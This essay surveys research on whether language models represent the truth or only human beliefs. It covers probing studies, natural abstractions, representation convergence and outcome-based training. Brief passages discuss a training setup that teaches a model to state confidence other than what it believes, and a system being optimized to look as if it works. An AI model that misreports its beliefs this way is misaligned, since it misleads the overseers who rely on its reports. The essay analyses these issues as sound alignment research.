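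The pseudonymous writer Janus proposed a different word, "simulator", in the essay *Simulators* (2022). Janus applies it to any model whose training rewards it for predicting its data, whether text, code or game states. The characters and processes a simulator can produce are called simulacra. A simulator can play a character who pursues goals without pursuing any itself. On this view, the model's output is the behaviour of a simulacrum, and the model's own knowledge, if it has any, must lie in the rules it uses to work out what comes next.

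Participants in the debate that followed disagreed about what these rules are. One compared them to the laws of motion, which allow many different orbits depending on where the planets start, but added that the laws of text are far more complicated and more centred on people. Another said that a pretrained model has pieces of a world model and can tell when each applies. Some pieces describe reality, and others describe things like Catholic theology or vampire lore. This participant doubted that the model stores the two kinds in recognizably different ways, because many true facts also matter only in certain contexts. If so, a label-free method might not find a single feature for either truth or human belief.

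Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He therefore objects to any account in which the model is only as capable as the people it learns from. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the line "2021, 43, 47" only had to multiply, but a model that sees "2021" and has to predict "43" must factor the number. Similarly, scientists writing a results section have the measurements, but a model that has read only the methods section must work out what the experiment would show. In the terms of the chain, the people who write such texts are right almost every time, so knowing the truth is worth nearly a full bit for each yes-or-no result.

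Yudkowsky argues that training rewards a model for predicting which errors a person will make, not for being error-prone itself. He compares the model to an actress who knows someone so well that she can play all of that person's mistakes without being prone to them herself. By this analogy, a language model needs a detailed model of human belief and may also have more accurate knowledge of its own.

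Some readers objected that Yudkowsky had drawn conclusions about the trained model from facts about the training task. Another objection was that a task's difficulty depends on how well one has to do it. Predicting the signals in one's own retina well enough to live like a typical person is clearly easier than predicting internet text almost perfectly, but this shows little about the tasks because the first standard is low and the second is high. Yudkowsky's defenders read him as claiming only that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, and his critics accept that claim.

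*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, uses the same point against the common argument that a model can't become smarter than the smartest person whose text it read. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares text prediction with predictive coding, a theory that the brain acquires a model of the world by constantly predicting its next sensory input. The comparison supports the idea that prediction can produce a world model, but it fails on the question of belief, because most text about tigers is shaped by someone's beliefs about them, unlike the light that reaches the eye from a tiger.

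### The worldview of the most accurate authors

Even if training rewards a model for knowledge of the world, it may not reward knowledge beyond what the best-informed people believe. A reader raised this worry with Burns, asking whether the worldview of "the best generally accurate authors" might predict text as well as the truth does. Burns conceded the point for many settings, but not for all.

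The bits calculation helps show when knowing the truth improves prediction. Suppose the best authors are right about 95% of questions. Some documents repeat their view, and others report a measurement that is right 99% of the time, with errors independent of the authors'. The table shows how many bits each kind of knowledge saves on one document about a question new to the model.

| Document | Model knows the best authors' view | Model knows the truth | Model knows both |
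|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the best authors' view | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Reports a measurement | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A model that could learn only the truth or the best authors' view would predict better with the truth if more than about 54% of the documents reported measurements. A larger model can learn both, and training rewards it for doing so. If it already has the best authors' view, learning the truth saves another 0.24 bits on each measurement. If it already knows the truth, learning the view saves another 0.29 bits on each document that repeats the view.

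Knowing the truth helps a model more than knowing what the best authors believe only on questions those authors get wrong, so the advantage shrinks as they improve. If they are right 99.5% of the time, learning the truth saves only another 0.03 bits on each measurement. Burns's example, a model that predicts future news from dated articles, is one of the cases where the truth helps more, because nobody who wrote before an event knew how it would turn out. On settled subjects with well-informed authors, pretraining gives a model little reason to disagree with them.

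### Models that learned from board games

Board games provide a cleaner test, because researchers know the true state of the game at every move. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) summarizes earlier work in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of Othello moves, without showing it the board or the rules. The model learned to play legal moves, and probes could read the position of the pieces from its activations. When the researchers altered this internal representation of the board, the model played moves that were legal on the altered board.

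The researchers' probing techniques succeeded only on a model trained on 16 million games of random legal moves. These games have no players with plans or opinions, so the experiment shows a world model with no author model. The same techniques worked poorly on a model trained on 132,921 games between people, which raised the question of whether human games would ever be enough.

Karvonen suspected that the human data set had been too small. He trained two models, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in 16 million chess games from the website Lichess. The larger model played legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess engine. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the model was not repeating memorized games.

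He then trained a linear probe for each square. On new games, the probes identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes on a model with random parameters. To check that the model used this information, he edited its activations to delete a piece it was about to move, without changing the written record of the game. With the edit, 92% of the model's moves were legal on the board without the piece, up from about 41% without the edit.

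The model had also learned about the players' skill. A probe on its activations could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% on the random model. Nobody had given the model any ratings, but strong and weak players make different moves in the same position, so estimating skill helps to predict the next move.

Karvonen changed how well the model played by subtracting its average activations in low-skill games from those in high-skill games and adding the difference back in during play. In ordinary games against Stockfish, this raised the larger model's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%. When each game began with 20 random moves, the win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the model had treated the random opening as a sign of weak players and predicted weak moves to match, even though it could find better ones.

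This experiment shows both a world model and an author model, and the author model determined how much of its chess ability the language model used. The experiment doesn't show which of the two would be easier to find on a disputed question. Both players can see the board, so their beliefs about the pieces' positions are true. A probe for where the pieces are and a probe for where the players think they are would give the same results. This is the case in the chain where authors are always right, and the truth saves as much as the belief does.

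Chess models can also play better than the people they learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models of 50 million parameters on Lichess games, one on players rated up to 1000, one on players up to 1300 and one on players up to 1500. They then varied the temperature, which controls how a model picks from its predictions. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move with the probability it predicts. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely move. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players.

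Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a majority vote. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, and players find the best one 40% of the time and otherwise choose at random. They then play the best move 42% of the time and each other move 2% of the time, so a model that always picks the most likely move plays the best one every time. The researchers also prove that a model that samples at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of the players it imitates if all the players contribute equally to the data, because its expected score is the average of theirs.

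The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature of the model trained on players rated up to 1000 raised its average chance of winning, as judged by Stockfish, by about two percentage points, and by more than five in some positions. It picked Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. The researchers think the third model failed to improve because stronger players vary less in their moves. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble an error-prone player rated 2000.

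These models must track the board to play at all, but their advantage over the players comes from pooling the players' choices, so that advantage is evidence only of an author model. Zhang and colleagues say their results show that a model can remove errors, not that it can find solutions no human expert could. A model can therefore outperform everyone who supervises it while its answers are still human opinion with the errors removed. Superhuman performance on a test does not show that a model has a view of its own that differs from what well-informed people would agree on.

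### Facts that no document states

Knowledge that a model could not have copied from anyone would be better evidence for a world model. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) looked for such knowledge in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning language models on five tasks from different domains, using examples that depended on a hidden fact but never stated it. After training, the models could state the hidden fact in words and use it in new kinds of questions, without writing out any reasoning first. In some cases they succeeded where models given the training examples in their prompt failed. GPT-4 did better than the earlier, weaker GPT-3.5.

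In the flood example, a model would do something similar if it inferred 47 deaths from the register, the payroll and the ledger. No author had stated the number, so the model could not have learned it by predicting what people say about the flood. The results therefore show a world model, at least for the small set of facts the researchers built into the training data. But fine-tuning on examples that all depend on one fact puts unusually strong pressure on a model to infer it. In ordinary text, the clues are scattered among far more irrelevant material, and people have often already drawn the conclusion.

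Models also appear to learn which sources are reliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarizes experiments in which models read claims from reliable and unreliable sources, along with examples that agreed with the reliable sources and contradicted the others. The models absorbed more from the reliable sources. This requires modeling both the author's beliefs and the world, because a model has to keep track of who said what and compare it with something other than the source. In the terms of the chain, the model learns a separate q for each source. But it learns q by checking the source against other text, so a source that repeats a widespread mistake could still look reliable.

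*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) tested prediction in a field where people do not know the answers in advance. Each item in its benchmark, BrainBench, pairs a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version whose results were altered. Human experts chose the version they thought was real. The researchers counted each language model as choosing the version with lower perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds a text. In an example from *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), a follow-up study, the original abstract has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered one 2.173, so the model counts as choosing the original.

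The language models did better than the experts, and a model that Luo and colleagues had tuned on neuroscience papers did better still. Models were also more likely to be right when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues think models may combine many noisy but related findings, more than any one person can keep in mind. One would expect this from a model that had learned the common cause of those findings. Their result is among the best evidence here that pretraining rewards modeling the world.

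Three other explanations remain possible. The model might recognize how neuroscientists write up real results or which results journals tend to publish, either of which would be an author model. Its pretraining data might have included a similar abstract. Or it might have learned what the field would expect. Beating individual experts does not rule that out, since a majority vote of 11 people who are each right 80% of the time is right about 99% of the time if their errors are independent. Comparing the model with the pooled answers of many experts would be a stricter test.

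*Beyond Human-Like Processing* reports that models trained on scientific text with the order reversed, which is unlike anything a person reads, also did very well on BrainBench. The paper concludes that language models are general pattern learners that don't need language in its human form. This result makes the models seem less like simulated neuroscientists, but people still wrote the text that was reversed, so a model trained on it can learn their opinions.

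### Why truth might become a direction

A model could learn many true facts, such as the capital of France and the language Churchill spoke, without having a general feature that marks new statements as true or false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why such a feature would appear. If true statements tend to occur alongside true ones, and false statements alongside false ones, a model can use the truth of one sentence to predict the next. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat becomes more likely after a claim that the Moon landing was a hoax.

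They built a small artificial language to test this. Each sequence contains a subject and its attribute, then a second subject and its attribute, such as a city's country followed by a person's nationality. In a fraction ρ of the sequences, both attributes are correct. In the rest, both are random. A model that has memorized the facts and notices that the first attribute is wrong can conclude that the second will be random. When there are very many possible attributes, noticing this reduces the model's loss on the second attribute by H(ρ) bits, which is 1 bit if half the sequences are correct and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

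A one-layer model trained with ρ at 99% learned in two phases. It memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches, and was then almost certain of the correct second attribute even in false sequences. A linear classifier could not tell true sequences from false ones using the model's activations until about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident about the second attribute in false sequences.

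The researchers also worked out how a simplified version of the model does this. It compares the attribute it has stored for the first subject with the attribute it has just read. When the two match, parts of its activations cancel, leaving a shorter vector than when they differ. The next step rescales every vector to the same length, which enlarges what remains of the shorter one and makes the following prediction more confident. The rescaling also lets a linear classifier separate true from false sequences, which was impossible before that step.

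Llama-3-8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters, shows signs of similar behaviour. The researchers tested it on statements about which languages people speak. After two false statements, it gave the correct answer in the next one a probability about 4.5 times lower than after two true statements. A linear classifier on activations from the middle and last layers could separate true from false statements with more than 95% accuracy. When the researchers shifted the activations towards the average for true statements, the probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false statements. They do not claim that Llama uses the mechanism from their small model.

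Their evidence that false statements cluster in real text is weaker. They used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked each event as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened, or somewhere in between. About 2% of the events they kept were "certain-false". Two events from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as chance would predict. But an article that accurately reports that a strike was called off and that nobody was injured contains two certain-false events and no false claims. The count therefore measures how denials cluster, and errors may cluster differently.

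The small model combines a world model with a simple author model. It uses its stored facts to judge whether a sequence is reliable, and uses that judgement to predict what comes next. This fits Burns's expectation that a predictor will represent truth because knowing whether the text so far is accurate helps it predict. But the researchers define the true attribute as the one that occurs most often with a subject in the training data, which matters for the dispute over whether models represent truth or human belief. The false attributes are random, so no wrong answer is as common as the right one. If most sequences about some subject gave the same wrong attribute, the model would presumably memorize that one and treat an author who gave the correct attribute as unreliable.

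## Agreement between independently trained models, and whether truth is a natural category

A model that treats the most frequent claims in its training text as true cannot distinguish facts from popular errors. Language models might still separate the two if any good predictor of the world learns truth as a category, regardless of its training text. In that case, models trained independently by different developers should become more alike as they improve, and this shared category should be fairly easy to find in each of them.

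### Natural abstractions

Alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarizes everything about an object that is relevant to things far away, and if the summary doesn't depend much on what counts as far away. His example in *Alignment By Default* (2020) is a tree. The exact positions of its cells have no predictable effect on someone across a field, because the motion of the air in between obscures their influence. A predictor with limited capacity can't track every molecule, so it must keep summaries, and Wentworth expects many different learners to keep the same ones.

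Wentworth distinguishes between a model having information and having a concept that people can identify within it. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but someone would still have to work out which molecules make up a tree. Neural networks trained without labels, however, often have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth put the chance at about 70% that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will represent human values in a similarly simple way. He was writing about values, but the same reasoning applies to truth. A model that predicts well must contain the information somewhere, and if truth is a natural category, that is a reason to expect the information in a form people can find.

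Wentworth then considered training such a model on labels that people supply, which are only a proxy for what the developers want. A model that already has the right concept can score well by using it, and Wentworth hoped that it would keep doing so. He worried that with enough data it would score better by modeling how people produced the labels. The data would have to be good enough to identify the right concept but too poor to reveal the labeling process, and he acknowledged that such data may not exist.

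Some invented numbers illustrate the window in which truth is the shortest explanation of the labels. Suppose a model has 1,024 candidate concepts, so picking out truth takes 10 bits, and people label yes-or-no questions with a 5% error rate. A learner that uses truth to predict the labels needs 0.29 bits per label, while one that uses an unrelated concept needs a full bit, so truth gives the shorter explanation after about 14 labels. Suppose also that a concept for what the labelers would say predicts every label, including the mistakes, but takes 100 bits more to locate than truth does. It becomes the shorter explanation after about 350 labels. If pretraining has already made human judgement easy to find, so that locating this concept takes only 10 bits more than locating truth, that happens after about 35 labels. If the mistakes are random, no concept predicts them, and truth remains the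 shortest explanation however many labels are added.

Wentworth gave this path a 10 to 20% chance of success if the model has a simple representation of human values, and about 10% overall. He thought the most likely failure was that developers would inadvertently optimize the system to look as if it worked.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one learner's concept must also be available to another. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

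- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once Alice knows Λ, one observation gives her no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container meets both conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two small regions some distance apart. Measuring either region gives almost exactly the same temperature. Once we know the temperature, the details of one region give essentially no information about those of the other, because collisions have scrambled them.

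Suppose Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent over two observations, X₁ and X₂, and Bob's variable also explains everything that connects them. Then Bob's variable determines Λ. Λ can be worked out from either observation, so it is part of what the two have in common, and Bob's variable must include all of that. Conversely, Alice can be sure of translation only if Λ can be worked out from each observation, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result still holds when there are small errors in the conditions. They also think many systems will come to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that still links one observation to the other.

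### A popular error can meet the same conditions

The theorem does not favour truth over opinion. Which of them is a natural latent depends on how the observations came about.

Suppose the people answering a yes-or-no question are now in two groups of 11, and each person checks the facts independently and is right 80% of the time. Either group's answers then leave less than 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the truth, and the two groups' answers are independent given the truth. The truth is therefore at least approximately a natural latent.

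If everyone instead repeats one equally reliable source, with an occasional slip of memory, either group's answers are enough to identify the source's claim almost perfectly. Given the claim, the two groups' answers are independent, so the claim is a natural latent. The truth fails both conditions. Reading one group's answers leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the truth, however large the group is, and someone who knows the truth can still learn about one group's answers by reading the other's. If Alice and Bob both model this text well, the theorem guarantees that Bob can recover Alice's variable for the claim, but it gives no such guarantee for the truth.

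Most subjects mix the two cases. In the invented mill-town flood, the deaths connect the burial register to the hospital ledger, while a film connects one anniversary article to the next. A model that reads everything can use both latents. *Alignment By Default* gives a general reason to expect human belief to be natural. It treats "human" as a natural abstraction because information about one person helps predict distant people. Shared beliefs are part of that information.

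Commenters on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal explanation of the theory, made a similar point. One observed that even if "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems superficially good but is actually bad" is one too, so anyone searching a model for the first has to separate it from mixtures of the two. This commenter guessed that training a strong model on weak labels works to the extent that the model represents "good" at a much larger scale than its superficial imitation, and that a concept's scale grows with the number of training examples in which it is useful. If that is right, whether truth or human belief is more salient depends on how often each one helps to predict text. Another commenter imagined painters who copy an arbitrary pattern of green lines until it becomes the emblem of an art movement that appeals to business owners. The pattern would then be worth remembering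 because it would reveal something about the owner of any house where it hangs, and repetition can make a myth a natural category in the same way.

Truth in general is also a different concept from the truth about one flood. A natural latent over two records of the flood is a number, but label-free methods need a feature that applies to statements on any subject. The most plausible candidate is a property shared by the sentences of one document, such as the accuracy of its author, which is the regularity that Ravfogel and colleagues exploited. But the author's credulity is also a property that those sentences share.

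### What the theory leaves open

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's work, splits his natural abstraction hypothesis into two claims. The universality hypothesis is that many learners use similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that those abstractions are functions of information repeated across many parts of a system. The reviewers found the general direction valuable but thought the theorems did not directly support several of the key claims. No theorem implied that learners under realistic training would choose these abstractions, and none showed that the abstractions come in distinct units. Nearly two years after Wentworth announced his plan to test the hypothesis empirically, there had been no major tests.

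Two of their objections matter especially for reading a model's knowledge. First, information theory does not account for the computation needed to extract information. Encrypting a message with a one-way function preserves all its information but makes it unreadable in practice. So even if Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's, computing the translation may be infeasible, and Christiano's question about the length of the simplest decoder remains open.

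Second, the result depends on how one divides the system into parts. The reviewers imagined two particles that are always on the same side of a line. Physicists describe such systems either by the two positions or by the centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The first description contains redundant information, since either position reveals the side, but the second need not contain any.

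The later theorems of Wentworth and Lorell cover two finite observations and tolerate small errors, which answers another of the reviewers' complaints, that earlier results held only in infinite limits. The theorems still depend on the division, because they explicitly assume that Alice and Bob agree on some way to split up what they observe. They also assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about those observations. A superhuman model is interesting because its predictions differ from people's, and the theorems do not apply directly where they differ. They could still cover a concept that people and the model both use for familiar things, and that the model then applies to unfamiliar ones.

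### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Evidence about whether real networks converge comes mostly from another field, the study of how networks arrange their inputs internally. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on one representation, and that it is a statistical model of reality. They named it after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. They gave three reasons for the convergence:

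1. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, so training on more tasks and data narrows the options.
2. Larger models can represent more functions, so they are more likely to come close to the best solution if there is one.
3. Deep networks favour simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly, so extra capacity does not scatter them among complicated alternatives.

A further step is needed to get from "one representation" to "a representation of reality". Huh and colleagues took it in an idealized world made up of events, where each kind of observation, such as an image or a sentence, corresponds one-to-one to an event. They considered networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. For the best such network f,

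f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + c

where a and b are observations, P(a | b) is the probability of finding a near b, and c is a constant. The right-hand side is large when two things occur together more often than chance would predict. Because each event has exactly one image and one sentence, images and sentences occur together at the same rates as the events do, so a vision network and a language network end up with the same dot products.

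"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" states that its argument strictly holds only when observations correspond one-to-one with the underlying events. An image cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption leaves out most of a picture. False beliefs raise a more serious problem. The sentence "we use only ten percent of our brains" describes nothing that happens in anyone's brain, but somebody wrote it, and that is also an event. If the reality on which models converge includes everything that generates the data, it includes people and their mistakes. Even if all three reasons for convergence are correct, the shared representation would still contain both what is true and what people believe.

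### Measuring how alike two networks are

Two networks usually have different numbers of activations, and no entry in one matches an entry in the other. Researchers therefore compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues used mutual nearest neighbours. To compare a language model with a vision model, they gave captions to one and the matching images to the other. For each item i they listed the k closest items in each network and counted the overlap:

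similarity = average over i of |Nₐ(i) ∩ N_b(i)| / k

A score of 1 means that the nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. If two of the ten captions nearest to a lighthouse caption in the language model have images among the ten nearest to the lighthouse photograph in the vision model, that item scores 0.2.

Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks were more similar to one another. Language models that predicted text better also resembled vision models more closely, and those with the closest resemblance did better on tests of common sense and school maths. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, which means that the two networks shared, on average, fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. This is still far above chance, since unrelated networks would score about 0.01 with 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues left open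 whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare all the distances at once. CKA also runs from 0 to 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such global scores rise with model size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks produce more accidental correlations for a fixed number of inputs. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match.

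Their correction is to shuffle the items, so that captions no longer go with their own images, and recompute the score many times. They take a high value of the shuffled scores as a threshold τ (usually one that only 5% of them exceed) and rescale the real score s:

corrected score = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

For example, the correction turns a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 into 0.14. Gröger and colleagues applied it to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly agree about which items are close to each other, but not about how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

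Agreement with vision models is the best evidence in this literature that language models learn about the world and not only about writers, because a vision model that has never read a caption cannot have picked up an author's opinion from the text. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, combined two language models with two vision models, using 800 image–caption pairs only to rotate the models' activations into a common space. On 200 new pairs, the closest image to a caption was the right one 54.0% of the time, compared with 52.5% for CLIP, a model trained on a very large number of such pairs. CLIP was clearly better at matching images to captions, with 58.0% against 41.5%.

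However, these tests concern surfers, lighthouses and other things that people can see and rarely get wrong. A vision model can't learn from images how much of the brain people use. The scores also compare whole representations. In the earlier example, with one activation for topic and a much smaller one for truth, truth accounted for 0.01% of the variance, and changing it would hardly alter any item's neighbours. Two networks could therefore score as nearly identical and still differ greatly in how prominently they encode truth.

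### Agreement about what

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation cannot settle what a shared representation is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If a creature's internal state occurs when it sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night, correlations alone cannot determine whether the state stands for "horse" or for "horse, or cow on a dark night". Similarly, a feature that is active for statements that are both true and popular could stand for either property, and finding it in ten models does not show which. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may have to look at how models use their representations in tasks. This resembles the headstone test for a model's own belief, in which an investigator alters a feature and checks which predictions change.

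*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise finds no consensus on what the networks are converging towards, and points out that similarity depends on the inputs researchers choose as well as on the models. Shared architecture also contributes to similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, finds that trained networks are less alike than networks with random parameters, with CKA scores of 0.612 and 0.864 respectively. Width inflates CKA, so the absolute numbers should be treated with caution, but untrained networks clearly can resemble one another. The paper concludes that language models converge in how they take in text and diverge in how they reason about it.

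Saha and colleagues mapped several language models into a common space and scored six-word sentences by how similarly the models represented them. The models agreed most about everyday scenes in plain words, such as someone sitting in a chair, and least about technical and biomedical statements, fragments and leftover web page text. The best predictor of agreement was how expected the sentence was, with a correlation of 0.19 after the researchers controlled for other properties. Agreement was also higher for sentences about mental states (0.15) and sentences that people found easy to picture (0.14).

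These correlations are small, and models can represent a sentence similarly without agreeing on whether it is true. Still, the pattern weakens the case for expecting convergence to reveal superhuman knowledge. Agreement was strongest on the kind of sentence people write often and weakest on specialized material, where a model would be most likely to know something its supervisors don't. The results for images point the same way. Vision models represented an image more similarly when more of them gave it the same label, and the measure counted agreement on incorrect labels as well as correct ones.

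### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

If models were converging only on the truth, their remaining mistakes should have little in common. Goel and colleagues tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what their accuracy predicts:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

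Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 81% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 0.3%. If they in fact agree on 87%, κ is about 0.30. The researchers calculate κ from the probabilities that models give to each option instead of from single answers. They found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. They also found that a strong student gains most from a weak supervisor when the two know different things, so growing similarity would reduce what one model can add to another.

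Kim and colleagues reached a similar result in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared more than 350 models. On one set of leaderboard questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

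The obvious explanation for these shared errors is that the models were trained on much of the same text and learned the same human mistakes from it. A tempting wrong option can also attract any reasoner, human or not, particularly on the harder questions that strong models still miss. Or the answer key may be wrong, since it records what the test writers believe. When several strong models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, an error rate measured against the key can't distinguish a shared misconception from shared knowledge that the test writers lacked.

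### Convergence that would favour truth

Agreement between models is informative only where the truth differs from popular opinion and the models have not read the same opinions. For example, two developers could train models on text from two communities that have had little contact and hold different myths, then ask both models questions that at least one community gets wrong.

| What the models answer | If human belief is what they share | If truth is what they share |
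|---|---|---|
| Each gives the answer common in its own text | Expected | Unlikely |
| Both give an answer common in both texts | Expected | Expected only if the answer is true |
| Both give the same answer, which is common in neither text | Unlikely | Expected if both texts contain enough evidence |

Only the last row clearly favours truth, and we can identify that result without an answer key. Suppose there are 20 questions with five possible answers each, and both models reject the popular answer every time. If they chose at random among the other four, they would agree on about five questions. The chance that they would agree on 15 or more is about four in a million.

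The models could also agree for reasons other than chance or truth. The same experts may have written for both communities, so the shared answer should be one that no author in either text gave. The models should have different architectures, since networks can resemble each other even before training. Finally, the answers should come from a label-free method applied to each model separately. If the answers appeared only when prompted, the agreement would show that both models know the truth, but the label-free method might still find popular opinion first in each.

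## What training on real outcomes changes

Models trained only on text can share a mistake because they learned from the same authors. But after pretraining, developers can use outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when an external check shows that its answer or action was right. These checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a predicted event happens, depend little on anyone's opinion. Such training gives researchers one of their best reasons to expect a model's own knowledge to become more salient relative to its model of human belief.

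### How a result changes the model

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. In one version of their method, each question takes four steps:

1. The model reads a yes-or-no question about an event, along with news headlines from before a chosen date.
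2. It writes four answers, each with some reasoning and a probability p that the event will happen.
3. Each answer earns a reward of −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.
4. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then makes the text of above-average answers more likely and the text of below-average answers less likely.

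Suppose the event happens and the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.25 and −0.49, which average −0.21. Training strengthens the first two answers, whose rewards are 0.20 and 0.12 above the average, and weakens the other two, whose rewards are 0.04 and 0.28 below it.

The squared error (p − y)² is called the Brier score, and lower is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is b and reports p expects a score of

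b(1 − b) + (p − b)²

which is lowest when p equals b. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting exactly what she believes.

A common version of the algorithm breaks this property because it also divides each group's results by their standard deviation. This can teach a model to state something other than what it believes, even when the reward is based on real events. Suppose an event is 95% likely and the model writes two answers, 0.95 and 1. If the event happens, the answer 1 scores 0.0025 higher. If it doesn't, 0.95 scores 0.0975 higher, so 0.95 does better on average. After the division, both differences have the same size, and the model learns to answer 1 because that answer scores higher 95% of the time. Turtel and colleagues saw this overconfidence in their model, which put 39.3% of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale with the division, compared with 7.9%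 without it.

When developers train on human approval instead, the reward in the third step comes from a person or from a model that predicts people's ratings. Suppose a model answers about 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, raters answer about 90% correctly, and the model's errors are independent of the raters'.

| What the model reports | Share of answers rewarded if raters decide | Share rewarded if outcomes decide |
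|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 86% | 95% |
| What the raters believe | 100% | 90% |

Training on approval favours the raters' beliefs by 14 percentage points, whereas training on outcomes favours the model's own knowledge by five, because repeating people's beliefs earns no reward when those beliefs are wrong. Training on outcomes should therefore strengthen features that predict the world. But if the model were right about only 80% of the questions, training on outcomes would favour the raters' beliefs by ten points. It favours the model's own knowledge only where that knowledge is more accurate than people's beliefs.

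### Go: predicting experts or predicting winners

The board game Go is a clean case because its rules determine the winner, regardless of people's opinions about the position. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in 2017 by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. The researchers also trained a second network with the same architecture on games between people. Each network takes a board position and outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win.

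The human-trained network learned mainly to predict the players' next moves. The self-taught network started with random parameters and played 4.9 million games in three days. For each move, the program searched many possible continuations, using the network to judge them. The network then learned to predict the eventual winner and the moves this search rated best. The researchers tested both networks on games between professionals.

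| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught for 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The error works like a Brier score, so giving both players an even chance would produce an error of 0.25. The human-trained network predicted expert moves better, but the self-taught networks were better at predicting the winner. One sentence in the manuscript has the human-trained network predicting winners better, but the reported errors contradict it. The self-taught player beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

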